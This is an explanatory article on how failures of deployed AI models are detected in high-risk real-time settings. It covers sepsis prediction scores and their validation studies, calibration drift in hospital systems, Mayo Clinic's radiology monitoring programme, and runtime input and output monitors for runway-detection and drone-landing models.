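# Monitoring deployed AI in high-risk real-time settings: how weaknesses and failures are found

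## What monitoring a deployed model means, and why testing beforehand is not enough

Monitoring a deployed model means measuring its inputs, outputs, operation and results to detect and explain failures. Developers normally test a model before release on cases they have already collected, with known answers. Monitoring begins after release, when new cases keep arriving and the right answer comes late or not at all. It matters most where a wrong output can injure someone within minutes or seconds, such as on hospital wards, in aircraft approaching a runway, or in driverless taxis.

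Hospital sepsis scores illustrate most of the vocabulary. Sepsis is a severe inflammatory response to an infection that damages the organs. One in three patients who die in a US hospital has it, according to government figures cited in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, an article from IHPI, a health policy institute at the University of Michigan. Treatment has to start early, but the early signs are ambiguous. Many hospitals therefore run software that computes a risk score from each patient's electronic record every few minutes and alerts staff when the score crosses a threshold.

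### The basic terms

A model is deployed when it moves from trial to use, as when a hospital switches on a sepsis score and its alerts begin to reach nurses. Monitoring that score might mean counting the alerts each week and checking, after discharge, how many of the flagged patients had sepsis. A monitor, more narrowly, is a component that observes the model and can raise an alarm or reject an output, such as a rule that withholds the score while a key blood test is missing.

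A weakness is a condition under which the model is more likely to fail, whether or not it has failed there yet. For example, Epic Systems, a large US vendor of hospital record software, sells a sepsis score whose current version is not accurate in a patient's first hour unless a blood count has come back (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*). A failure mode is a recurring kind of failure with recognisable conditions and effects. *Defining Replicability of Prediction Rules* (2023) describes one in the earlier version of Epic's score, which raised so many false alarms associated with COVID-19 that the University of Michigan's hospital switched it off in April 2020.

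The true label is the correct answer for a case, and for sepsis somebody has to construct it afterwards. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as septic if a standard organ dysfunction score rose by at least two points around the time of a suspected infection. They inferred that suspicion from clinicians' orders for cultures and antibiotics. Nobody can therefore compute the label until staff have acted, and a septic patient whom nobody tested or treated is recorded as not having sepsis.

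Two measures of model quality recur, AUROC and calibration. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counting half; 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. If a sepsis score has an AUROC of 0.63, a random patient who develops sepsis will have a higher score than a random patient who does not about 63% of the time. Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Among patients given a predicted risk of 10%, about 10 in 100 should develop sepsis (P(Y = 1 | predicted risk = p) = p). AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If a fault halved every predicted risk, AUROC would stay the same, but an alert threshold of 10% would now catch only patients whose risk was really 20% or more.

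A distribution shift is a difference between the data used to build a model and the data it now receives. If X is the inputs and Y is the correct answer, their joint distribution is P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y | X), and either factor can change. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) defines covariate shift as a change in P(X) while P(Y | X) stays the same. This happens, for example, when a hospital begins to admit older patients than those in the training data. Concept shift is a change in P(Y | X). For example, when medical experts replaced the Sepsis-2 criteria, which were based on inflammation, with Sepsis-3, which is based on organ dysfunction, the same vital signs could have a different correct answer. COVID-19 caused both shifts at once, since it filled wards with a new kind of patient and changed what a fever implied about sepsis.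 Butler and colleagues regard such mixtures as the usual case in healthcare.

Telling the shifts apart matters because they need different fixes. Butler and colleagues imagine a sepsis model that passes every test at the hospital that built it and then fails at a second one. The inputs at the two sites differ, so analysts try importance weighting, which gives more weight to the training cases that resemble the new patients. This barely helps, because the hospitals use different monitoring equipment and the same patient produces different readings on each. Cross-validation at the first hospital could not have revealed this difference. The right fix is to calibrate the measurements.

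### High-risk, real-time settings and their three time scales

A setting is high-risk when an error can do serious harm. It is real-time when a decision must be made before anyone can establish the right answer. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, told IHPI that sepsis is "something we can know occurs with certainty after the fact"; doctors often cannot tell while it is developing. Hospital staff have hours, or at worst minutes, to act, while a landing aircraft or a robotaxi has seconds.

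Monitoring in such settings runs on three time scales. For a single decision, which takes milliseconds to minutes, monitoring helps determine whether to act on the model's output. No true label exists yet, so a monitor can use only the input, the output and the model's internal signals.

Monitoring a stream of cases over days to months means checking whether the inputs or the error rate have changed, so counts matter more than any one mistake. In the 2020 Michigan switch-off, for example, the warning was the frequency of false alarms, which no single alert could show. Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* describes a similar rise in alerts across the country and recommends watching alert volume, both to spare overworked staff and to detect possible distribution shift.

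Incident reports are slower still. People file them after harm or a near miss, sometimes because the law requires it. The reports usually include a known outcome and an account of what happened, but they cover only the failures somebody noticed.

### Silent failures

Engineers have long monitored software by tracking how fast a system responds, how much traffic it carries, whether it is available and how often it returns an error. These measures can reveal a crashed server, but not a sepsis score that arrives every 15 minutes, on time and in the right format, and is far too low for a patient who is becoming septic. Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, call such cases "silent failures", in which the system stays available and returns technically valid responses while its predictions deteriorate. This can happen without a bug in the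 code. If a laboratory began to report one blood value in a different unit, every program between the laboratory and the ward might run without an error while the scores went wrong.

Detecting a silent failure requires evidence about whether the model's outputs are correct, and there is little proof that existing tools provide it. Naveed and colleagues reviewed 94 sources, 37 of them academic and the rest mostly vendors' websites and preprints. Of the 78 that present a monitoring approach or tool, 45 offer no formal evaluation, 24 report tests offline or under controlled conditions, and 9 evaluate monitoring in live production. The review excluded methods that practitioners had neither developed nor used and that had no evidence of real deployment, so the figures describe what organisations run or can buy and omit many laboratory techniques.

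Coverage is thinnest in areas that matter for real-time use. Only two of the 94 sources monitor concept shift, and only one deals with models that run on edge devices, which are in the vehicle or machine itself rather than in a data centre. Fifteen name missing true labels as an obstacle. Some labels arrive late or never arrive, and others are lost because somebody acted on the prediction. For example, a patient who gets antibiotics after an alert may never develop the sepsis that the model predicted.

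### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model was a penalised logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of patient data into a risk of sepsis. Epic had built and validated it on 405,000 patient encounters, and it had passed Epic's tests with a reported AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83.

Singh and his colleagues at Michigan then tested the model independently in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). They used the scores it had computed every 15 minutes for 27,697 adults over 38,455 hospitalisations between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 (7%) of those hospitalisations. The model's AUROC was 0.63. At an alert threshold of 6, it raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalisations (18%) but missed 1,709 of the septic patients (67%).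 It caught the other 843, so only about one flagged patient in eight had sepsis. Among the patients it caught, 183 had not received antibiotics in time, or 7% of all the septic patients.

The gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures came largely from what each side counted as a correct warning. Singh told IHPI that Epic had identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated the onset of sepsis to the moment a clinician intervened, such as by ordering antibiotics. The model also used antibiotics as an input, so its score could jump after a doctor had ordered them and still count as correct in such a test, even though the ward had received no warning. The Michigan group excluded scores from after clinicians had intervened. Singh granted that Epic's analysis was not wrong by its own definition, but he thought that definition was the wrong one for hospitals and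 patients. Michigan Engineering's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports the same timing mismatch in a later evaluation on 77,000 hospitalised adults.

Epic disputed the findings. In a statement quoted by Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said the set-up was hypothetical, left out the tuning that hospitals need to do before going live, and used a threshold too low for ordinary doctors and nurses. It added that the model, used in real time, would probably have found 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. The objection to the threshold is partly fair, because a higher one would have produced fewer alerts. But a higher threshold would also have missed at least as many septic patients, and changing it cannot improve the AUROC, which takes in every threshold. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis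 of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) shows that Michigan's result was not just bad luck. It combined three studies of the original model, covering 922,754 cases, and obtained a pooled AUROC of 0.65. The results varied enormously between sites, which lends some support to Epic's argument about local tuning.

Epic overhauled the model in 2022. The second version uses gradient-boosted trees (many small decision trees, each correcting the ones before it), and hospitals can adjust it to their own historical data. Epic also adopted the Sepsis-3 definition, which a spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review, in *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, was the best one for the new model. Wong and colleagues evaluated this version on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, with data from live use and after each site had tuned it:

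| Health system | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC | Score threshold that catches 60% of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 5.9% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 7.1% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.7% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 2.2% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The new version ranked patients better than the original at every site. The original, which ran silently for comparison, had AUROCs between 0.65 and 0.84. The score needed to catch the same share of cases ranged from 14 to 37, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could end up with an alarm that behaved very differently. Staff would have to look at 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that developed within the next 12 hours. The AUROC figures also leave out septic patients who met the criteria in their first hour with no blood count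 available, a group that made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan.

The result also depends heavily on the unit of counting. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that the second version has an AUROC of 0.86 when each hospital stay counts once and 0.62 when each prediction counts separately, with about 24 false alerts for every true one. Nurses receive alerts one at a time, so the lower figure is closer to their experience.

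Epic told TechTarget in 2026 that the studies in the meta-analysis had mostly examined its first-generation models. That is a fair description of the evidence, but according to Epic's own figures, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version in August 2025, when 731 hospitals were using the second.

Even a careful local test can go out of date. *AI Gone Astray* (Yang, Karstens and colleagues, 2022) used public hospital data to build imitations of commercial sepsis models. One of them, a neural network that used Epic's input features but was not Epic's own model, fell from an AUROC of 0.729 to 0.525 over a decade, which is close to guessing. Only some of the imitations declined, but a single test at launch would not have detected this decline.

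### What NIST found

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as NIST AI 800-4, surveys the field. It draws on a review of 87 papers and on three workshops held in April and May 2025, one with 33 federal staff, one with 26 outside experts and one with 157 attendees. Two reviewers sorted the workshop statements by theme.

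Rao and colleagues give three reasons for monitoring after release: it can confirm that a system works reliably under real conditions, track unforeseen outputs, and reveal unexpected consequences of using the system in a new or changing context. Tests before release mostly take place in controlled settings, and an AI system may behave differently even when the same input is repeated.

They divide monitoring into six categories. Functionality monitoring checks whether the system still works as intended, and operational monitoring checks whether its infrastructure provides a consistent service. Human factors monitoring covers how people interact with the system, including whether it is transparent to them. The other three are security, compliance with laws and standards, and large-scale impacts on human flourishing.

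The document's central finding is that best practices, validated methods and even a common terminology are still "nascent". This is based on what practitioners and published authors said, not on trials of the methods, and the document was written mainly with generative AI in mind. Still, the finding is consistent with how few live evaluations Naveed and colleagues found.

Most of what follows concerns functionality. Rao and colleagues report that, in this category, people worried more about how to measure than about what to measure. One attendee asked, "How to detect when a model becomes stale?" People lacked agreed baselines, thresholds for intervening and good ground-truth labels.

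To monitor a deployed model, engineers record what it receives and returns, check individual inputs and outputs, detect failures as they happen and changes across many cases, and estimate the error rate while true labels are missing. They then identify the kinds of cases the model fails on, explain why it fails, and repair it.

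## What a live system records, and what hospital records show about decline

A monitoring team can only investigate what the system recorded while the model was running. If a hospital keeps only the alerts, nobody can later tell whether a septic patient's low score came from a missing blood test, an old reading or the model itself. *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (2025) recommends recording inputs, outputs, system states and errors in a searchable form with synchronised timestamps, so that staff can reconstruct what the system did.

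### Signals and when they become available

For a hospital sepsis score, the main signals arrive in roughly this order:

| Signal | Example | When it is available |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Heart rate, blood count, recent orders | When the model runs |
| Missing fields | No blood count yet | When the model runs |
| Data delay | A blood pressure reading that took three hours to reach the record | When the model runs |
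| Model version | Software release, alert threshold | When the model runs |
| Output | Risk score, whether an alert fired | When the run ends |
| Human response | A nurse acknowledges or overrides the alert; a doctor orders antibiotics | Minutes to hours later |
| Outcome | Whether the patient had sepsis | Days to weeks later |

Everything down to the output is available immediately because the software uses or produces it when computing the score. As it reads the inputs, it can also count the empty fields and compare each reading's timestamp with the current time. The human response depends on somebody seeing the alert and acting. The outcome comes last because somebody has to establish it afterwards. Sepsis labels usually take days to weeks because they depend on billing codes or on a person reading the chart (Kopanitsa, 2026, *Validation is not enough*). A model that predicts events over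 30 days adds a further wait because no patient counts as a negative case until the 30 days are over.

The model version is easy to leave out of a log. Without it, a jump in scores after a software update looks just like a change in the patients. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* lists software updates among the things to monitor, along with response times and how often physicians override the algorithm.

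Operational signals, or telemetry, are data about how a system is running, as opposed to whether its answers are correct. Missingness is the share of expected input fields that are empty when the model runs. If 6 of 40 fields are empty, missingness is 15%. Data delay, or latency, is the time between a measurement and its arrival at the model. Feature availability is whether an input exists at all. It changes if, for example, a laboratory drops a test or a ward stops filling in a form.

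An empty field can carry information. Doctors tend to order certain blood tests when they are worried, so a model may learn that a patient without those tests is probably doing well. If the hospital then starts ordering the tests for everybody, or the results begin to arrive late, an empty field no longer means what it did in the training data, but the model will still treat it as a sign that the patient is doing well.

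### Four unchanged systems over 18 to 24 months

Yang and colleagues showed that such decline is possible by testing imitation sepsis models on public data. Kopanitsa looked for it in four AI systems that clinicians at one large healthcare organisation were using. Nobody changed the models, their input definitions, their alert thresholds or their intended use during the study, and Kopanitsa excluded any system that had been retrained. The observation periods lasted 18 to 24 months, and each system made between 68,000 and 1.24 million predictions.

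System A predicted whether a ward patient would need intensive care within 24 hours. System B was a sepsis alert. System C helped outpatient specialists with a diagnosis, and System D used measurements from CT and MR scans to predict a bad outcome within 30 days. Kopanitsa compared three phases: validation before launch, the first six months of use ("early") and all later use ("mature").

| System | Predictions | Usual wait for the outcome | AUROC: validation, early, mature | Calibration slope: validation, early, mature |
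|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,240,000 | 1–3 days | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 |
| B | 410,000 | 3–14 days | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 |
| C | 96,000 | 2–8 weeks | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 |
| D | 68,000 | 7–30 days | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 |

A calibration slope of 1 means that differences in predicted risk are as large as the real differences between patients. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too spread out. In System A's first six months, the slope dropped to 0.88, while the AUROC fell by 0.01, which is within the statistical uncertainty. A hospital that monitored only AUROC would have missed the decline. The pattern also holds with a three-month cut-off, where the average fall across the four systems was 0.08 in slope and 0.01 in AUROC.

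System D fits this pattern less well. Its AUROC fell by 0.07 in total, the most of the four, including 0.03 in the first six months. Its calibration slope fell less than A's or B's, and in the early phase the slope's confidence interval still included 1. Kopanitsa's conclusion that calibration drift comes first and dominates fairly describes A and B. But a team that checked only the slope of a scan-based model like D would have underestimated its decline, so it makes sense to track both AUROC and slope.

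### What a slope of 0.71 does near an alert threshold

The calibration slope comes from a simple model of how real risk relates to predicted risk. Write logit(p) for the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). Analysts then fit

logit(real risk) = a + b · logit(predicted risk),

where b is the slope and a is the intercept. Perfect calibration means a = 0 and b = 1. As long as b is positive, the order of the patients does not change, so AUROC can stay almost still while b falls.

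If System A gives one patient a 10% risk of needing intensive care and another a 30% risk, the second patient's predicted odds are 3.9 times the first's. With a slope of 0.71, the actual ratio is 3.9 to the power 0.71, or about 2.6, so the model overstates the difference between the two patients.

The effect of an alert threshold depends on the intercept as well as the slope. In System A, the intercept went from 0.02 at validation to −0.36 in mature use. If Kopanitsa fitted the slope and intercept together, a predicted risk of 10% meant a real risk of 10% at validation and about 13% in mature use. If the ward had set its alert at 10%, patients with scores between 7% and 10% would now have real risks above 10% but would not trigger an alert. Above a predicted risk of about 22%, the system would overestimate risk instead. A predicted 30% would mean about 28%, and a predicted 80% only 65%, so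 a ward with a threshold in this range would get alerts for some patients whose real risk was below it.

However, Kopanitsa does not state how the intercept was fitted. Many analysts estimate it separately, with the slope held at 1. In that case, −0.36 means that the model overstated risk on average, the crossover is much lower, and a ward with a 10% threshold would probably get too many alerts instead of too few. The slope alone shows that a fixed threshold no longer selects the patients it was chosen for, but a hospital needs the full fitted curve to know whether the model overstates or understates risk at that threshold.

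### Which signals moved with the decline

Kopanitsa then tested which signals were associated with a falling calibration slope by comparing each system's slope in successive periods, normally months, with its logs for the same periods. The coefficients below are standardised so that signals in different units can be compared. A negative coefficient means that the slope was lower when the signal was higher.

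| Signal | System A | System B | System C | System D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing inputs | −0.42 | −0.38 | −0.24 | −0.21 |
| Data delay | −0.35 | −0.27 | −0.08* | −0.23 |
| Change in available inputs | −0.22 | −0.34 | −0.19 | −0.37 |
| Change in how common the outcome was | −0.18 | −0.16 | −0.07* | −0.08* |
| Change in patient demographics | −0.05* | −0.04* | −0.03* | −0.06* |
| Alert acknowledgements and overrides | −0.07* | −0.06* | not available | not available |

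*The 95% confidence interval includes zero.

Missing inputs were clearly associated with decline in all four systems, and data delay in three. Demographics showed almost no association. Kopanitsa repeated the pooled analysis four times, leaving out one system each time, and the operational signals explained an additional 21% to 28% of the variation in slope, compared with 5% to 7% for the population measures. In A and B, the fields most often missing were recent vital signs, pending laboratory results and unfinished notes. This looks more like a change in how and when the hospital produced its data than in who the patients were.

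Telemetry is useful in practice because it is available sooner than outcomes. For System C, a team could count the empty fields on the same day but would wait up to eight weeks for each batch of diagnoses. Kopanitsa recommends using telemetry to trigger an investigation and outcomes to confirm it later. The study found that the operational signals changed before or alongside the decline, but it gives no typical lead time, so a hospital cannot tell from it how much warning to expect.

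The coefficients do not establish causation. A system observed for two years yields only about two dozen monthly data points, and any two quantities that both drift steadily over that time will correlate. Including a term for time in the pooled analysis helps, but it cannot separate the effect of missing data from the effects of other changes on the same wards. All four systems belonged to one organisation. They are anonymous, so outsiders cannot check what happened to any of them.

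Clinicians' responses to the scores may also explain part of the fall in slope. If ward staff act on System A's high scores and keep some of those patients out of intensive care, the model will look overconfident because its scores helped prevent the admissions it predicted. Kopanitsa acknowledges this feedback but did not model it. Methods for handling outcomes altered by the prediction belong with the estimation of error rates. The study excluded retrained or adjusted systems, so its results describe what happens to unmaintained models.

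### Mayo Clinic's radiology programme

*Clinical AI Beyond Development* reviewed the literature and found that published accounts of live monitoring are still scarce. One of the most detailed, *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026), describes how Mayo Clinic, a large US hospital group, monitors 17 radiology algorithms that it built itself. Most of the algorithms outline organs or process images, and together the 17 run more than 10,000 times a week. The first entered use in 2019, but systematic monitoring began only in the spring of 2024. Before then, the team often learned of a problem when a radiologist complained that a result was missing.

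Every day, the programme's software emails IT staff about crashes and high memory use, and anyone who sees a bad result can file a ticket. Once a week, the team checks how often each algorithm ran, how often it failed, and whether the scanners, scan settings or patients have changed. Once a year, the team reviews each algorithm in full and asks its users what they think of it.

The simplest signal, the weekly number of runs, was one of the most useful. It fell to zero for two algorithms. One, which traces nerve fibres in brain scans, had stopped receiving images because the routing software selected them by the text description that the scanner attaches to each series, and someone had changed that description. A change in the technical infrastructure had cut off the other, which outlines the prostate for radiotherapy. The team repaired the routing for the first and retired the second, because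 a suitable alternative was already in use. Neither algorithm had crashed, so a check for error messages would have missed both problems.

Run counts work less well for algorithms that are rarely used. The two algorithms that stopped had averaged about 30 runs a week, so a week with none clearly stood out. A few of the others run only three or four times a week. If scans arrive at random, an algorithm that averages four runs a week will have a week with no runs about once a year by chance. Counts also reveal little about whether anyone uses the results, since the software processes many scans in advance in case a radiologist wants them. Cook and colleagues tried other measures, such as radiologists' clicks on "accept", "rework" or "reject", but these miss people who read a result without clicking. An unusual rise in clicks on one algorithm came from one new user who was responding to the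 wrong results, and the team improved its training material for users.

A harder case involved an algorithm that outlines the arteries of the neck and the base of the brain. It failed increasingly often during 2024. Specialists filed tickets, but each failure looked different and nobody could find the cause. At the annual review, the team looked at all the failures together and saw that many came from a new type of CT scanner. The algorithm was failing on very large images and very thin slices, which the new scanners often produce and the training data had lacked. Some images from these scanners went through without trouble, so the scanner itself was not at fault. The team could identify the cause only because its logs included image size and slice thickness for successful runs as well as failed ones. The team stopped sending the algorithm images larger than 512 × 512 pixels or with slices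 thinner than 0.5 mm, and began work on a new model.

Those failures made more work for staff. Specialists took a median of 44 minutes per case without an AI outline, compared with 19 minutes when they had one to correct. Some runs also went on for more than an hour before failing, longer than a specialist needed to do the whole job by hand.

Almost everything the automated checks found was a technical failure, in which the algorithm produced no output. Cook and colleagues distinguish this from an algorithmic failure, in which the software finishes normally but gives a wrong result, such as an outline in the wrong place. A person has to find those failures. Mayo has an advantage that most hospitals lack, because it saves the outlines from three algorithms after specialists have corrected them. Routine work therefore produces a true label for each of those outlines, but not for a sepsis score.

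The programme draws on radiologists, imaging specialists, IT staff, scanner technologists and the development team, but Cook and colleagues give no total for hours or money. *Hidden labor, monitoring, and exit burdens after hospital operational AI deployment* describes monitoring as a recurring service that includes weekly reviews and reading dashboards, and warns that hospitals that treat it as general IT overhead may not notice whether their staff can take on the work. Good cost figures would help, because a hospital with 17 algorithms and no development team would presumably struggle to copy Mayo's programme.

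### Sharing the work between hospitals

One answer to the staffing problem is a shared monitoring service. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, tested one at two NHS trusts in the UK. "Federated" means patient data stay inside each hospital and only summary results go to a common dashboard. The researchers simulated live use by running old chest X-rays, 898 at one site and 564 at the other, through two commercial AI products as though patients were arriving. On average, results reached the dashboard 20 seconds after an image came in.

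FAMOS tracked the images, the AI's findings and whether human readers agreed with those findings. It flagged 78 of the 898 images at the first site as unusual. That count means little, because the researchers had set the threshold so that slightly under a tenth of the images would exceed it. Luis and colleagues report that 90% of the flagged images had real quality problems, mostly badly positioned patients, although their breakdown covers only 66 of the 78. The AI's findings were mostly stable. Statistical charts signalled a change in three kinds of finding for one product and one kind for the other, but some of these signals may be due to chance, because there were many charts and the analysis did not correct for their number.

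Four readers at each hospital judged 180 X-rays apiece over ten sessions. Their agreement with the AI was steady at the first hospital but rose from about 70% to a little over 80% at the second. This could be automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without checking it, or the readers may have learned when to trust the AI. Luis and colleagues could not tell which, because they had no true labels in this part of the study. No individual reader's record crossed the limits the researchers had set for a real change.

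The most useful lesson, learned by accident, is that logs need to be kept for longer than the slowest label takes to arrive. The platform deleted raw data after 30 days, and the researchers collected the second site's data too late. The results on images and AI findings come from one hospital as a result, so the sharing itself is largely untested. The same setting would do more damage in a real service. Diagnoses for Kopanitsa's System C took two to eight weeks to arrive, so a 30-day log would have lost many of the inputs before anyone knew whether the predictions were right. Several of the FAMOS researchers work for Newton's Tree, the company that makes the platform. Luis and colleagues call for longer trials in live use.

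### How many US hospitals monitor their models

*A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* (Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues, 2026) reports that "only 58.1%" of US hospitals monitored AI after installing it in 2024, and that most of those lacked continuous drift detection. The original survey contradicts the conclusion a reader would draw from this figure, that the other 42% do nothing.

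Conteh and colleagues took the figure from *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025), which analysed an annual survey by the American Hospital Association. A government brief on the same survey, *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), gives the wording of the question. Respondents reported what share of their hospital's predictive models had undergone "post-implementation evaluation or monitoring" with local data, choosing from all, most, some, few, none or "don't know".

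The 58% are the hospitals that answered "all" or "most". Another 20% answered "some" or "few", which brings the total to 79% after rounding. About 18% did not know, and about 3% reported no monitoring. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, which uses the same survey, also counts a hospital only if it evaluates most or all of its predictive models. This is a reasonable standard, but the figure is misleading when quoted without the definition. The survey question also did not ask about drift detection.

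All these percentages refer to the 71% of US hospitals that used predictive AI in 2024. Roughly four in ten of all US hospitals therefore both used predictive models and monitored most or all of them. Among hospitals using predictive AI, the monitoring rate was 62% for those in a larger system and 38% for independent ones.

In other respects the survey probably overstates how well hospitals monitor their AI. "Evaluation or monitoring" covers a single audit a month after installation as well as a daily check, so we can't tell from the 79% how many hospitals would notice a decline like System A's. Hospitals also reported on themselves, usually through their chief information officer, and only 51% responded in 2024. Chang and colleagues weighted the results to correct for known differences between hospitals that responded and those that didn't, but hospitals that take monitoring seriously may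 still have been more willing to respond.

The figures also predate a large rise in hospitals' adoption of generative AI. In *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) found in the 2025 round of the survey that 77% of hospitals had adopted generative AI, more than double the rate a year earlier. They did not measure monitoring, and the 2024 monitoring question covered only predictive models.

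## Checking each input and output as it arrives

Weekly counts and calibration checks come too late to help a landing aircraft. If the aircraft uses a camera system to find the runway, its computers have to decide within a fraction of a second whether to use the system's output for each image, and nobody on board has the true label. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) sorts the monitors that can support this decision into three kinds and tests one of each on the same runway detector.

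### Three kinds of monitor

An operational design domain (ODD) monitor uses rules to check whether the system is working under the conditions its designers intended. For a runway detector, one rule might require the aircraft to be within three nautical miles of the runway. Hospitals use similar rules, such as Mayo Clinic's limit on image size for its artery-outlining algorithm.

An out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor checks whether the input resembles the training data. An image can satisfy every operating rule and still look unlike anything in the training set, for example because dirt on the lens has blurred it.

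An OMS monitor looks for signs of error in what the model produces, such as unusual values in a hidden layer or low confidence in the output. It can only run once the model has at least partly processed the input, whereas ODD and OOD monitors can run beforehand. Dario and colleagues therefore run the ODD monitor first, then the OOD monitor, the model, and finally the OMS monitor. Any of the three monitors can reject the image.

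Many researchers use "OOD detection" more loosely, for any method that flags unusual inputs, including methods that use the model's hidden layers or output. Dario and colleagues classify this last group as OMS monitors, because an unusual internal value may come from an unusual input or from the model processing an ordinary one incorrectly. By that definition, most published "OOD detectors" are OMS monitors.

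### Familiar inputs can fail and unfamiliar ones can succeed

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) introduced the term "out-of-model-scope" (OMS). A model's scope is the set of inputs it answers correctly, and every other input is OMS. Whether an input is out-of-distribution (OOD) depends only on the data, but two models trained on the same data can make different mistakes and so have different scopes.

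They illustrated the difference with a classifier for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. It classified 93.7% of the test images correctly. When they brightened the images by factors of 2, 3 and 4, accuracy fell to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9%. Yet the model still recognised a cat in a photograph brightened by a factor of 4, and it misclassified an unaltered photograph of a frog. A perfect OOD monitor would have rejected the correct classification and accepted the wrong one. It is also hard to say where OOD begins, because the model still classified about four in five images correctly at the mildest setting.

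Guérin and colleagues then measured how many errors a perfect OOD monitor would miss. They could simulate one because they knew which images they had altered or taken from elsewhere. They tested it in 54 scenarios, pairing 27 OOD test sets with each of two neural networks. The monitor did best when the OOD images belonged to classes the model had never seen, because every answer to those images was wrong by definition. Even then, the median share of errors caught was below 93%, because the model also made mistakes on familiar images. The monitor missed more errors when the OOD images were blurred or brightened versions of familiar ones, or contained small changes designed to mislead the model.

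These figures depend on the share of inputs that are unfamiliar. Suppose a model is wrong on 5% of familiar inputs and on every unfamiliar one. If half the inputs are unfamiliar, a perfect OOD monitor catches about 95% of the errors. If only one input in 100 is unfamiliar, it catches about 17%. Unfamiliar inputs are usually much rarer in live use than in a benchmark, so most of the errors may come from inputs that look familiar.

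### Range rules on position and attitude

The ODD monitor in the runway experiment compares six measurements with fixed limits. Together, the limits describe a cone of normal landing approaches:

| Measurement | Allowed range |
|---|---|
| Distance to the runway along the approach | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles (about 150 m to 5.6 km) |
| Vertical path angle | −3.8° to −2.2° |
| Lateral path angle | −4° to 4° |
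| Roll | −10° to 10° |
| Pitch | −8° to 0° |
| Yaw | −10° to 10° |

The monitor accepts an image if every measurement is within its lower and upper limits. It needs sensors other than the camera, such as GPS for position and an inertial unit for attitude. Engineers can read and verify each rule separately, which makes the monitor easier to certify than a neural network.

A range rule fails when it omits a condition that matters. The full ODD in the experiment also requires clear daylight, distinctive runway markings and an unobstructed view. The dataset had no weather records, so the monitor would have accepted an aircraft in the right position even in thick fog.

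*Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) describes flight tests of range rules. A drone stood in for an air taxi, with a downward-facing camera and a model for detecting people (mannequins, in the test) near the landing pad. The rules allowed heights of 20 to 50 m, speeds up to 10 m/s and camera angles within 10° of vertical. The researchers deliberately broke these rules in six of the twelve flights, for example by flying at 80 m or tilting the camera by 45°.

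The team labelled 587 of the 6,993 images by hand. Across all flights, the model's precision (the share of its detections that were real) was 0.74 and its recall (the share of people it found) was 0.51. Within the ODD, precision was 0.96 and recall 0.87. This large improvement would be smaller on ordinary flights, which would break the rules less often and less severely. Even in the conditions it was meant for, the model missed about one person in eight.

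### Limits on brightness, saturation, entropy and edges

Torens and colleagues also used four simple properties to check whether an image resembles the training images. Each lies between 0 and 1:

- Brightness is the mean grey value of the pixels divided by 255.
- Saturation is the mean colour saturation divided by 255. Haze lowers it.
- Entropy measures how varied the grey values are and serves as a substitute for contrast. If p(i) is the share of pixels with grey value i, entropy is −Σ p(i) · log₂ p(i), divided by its maximum of 8.
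- Edge amount is the share of pixels that score at least 25 after a Laplace filter, which responds to abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels.

Engineers set the limits by computing each property for every training image, fitting a smooth curve (a beta distribution) to the results and cutting off the extremes, for instance the outermost 1%. Dario and colleagues reject an image if any of the four properties falls outside its limits. The method needs only the training images and can run before the model does.

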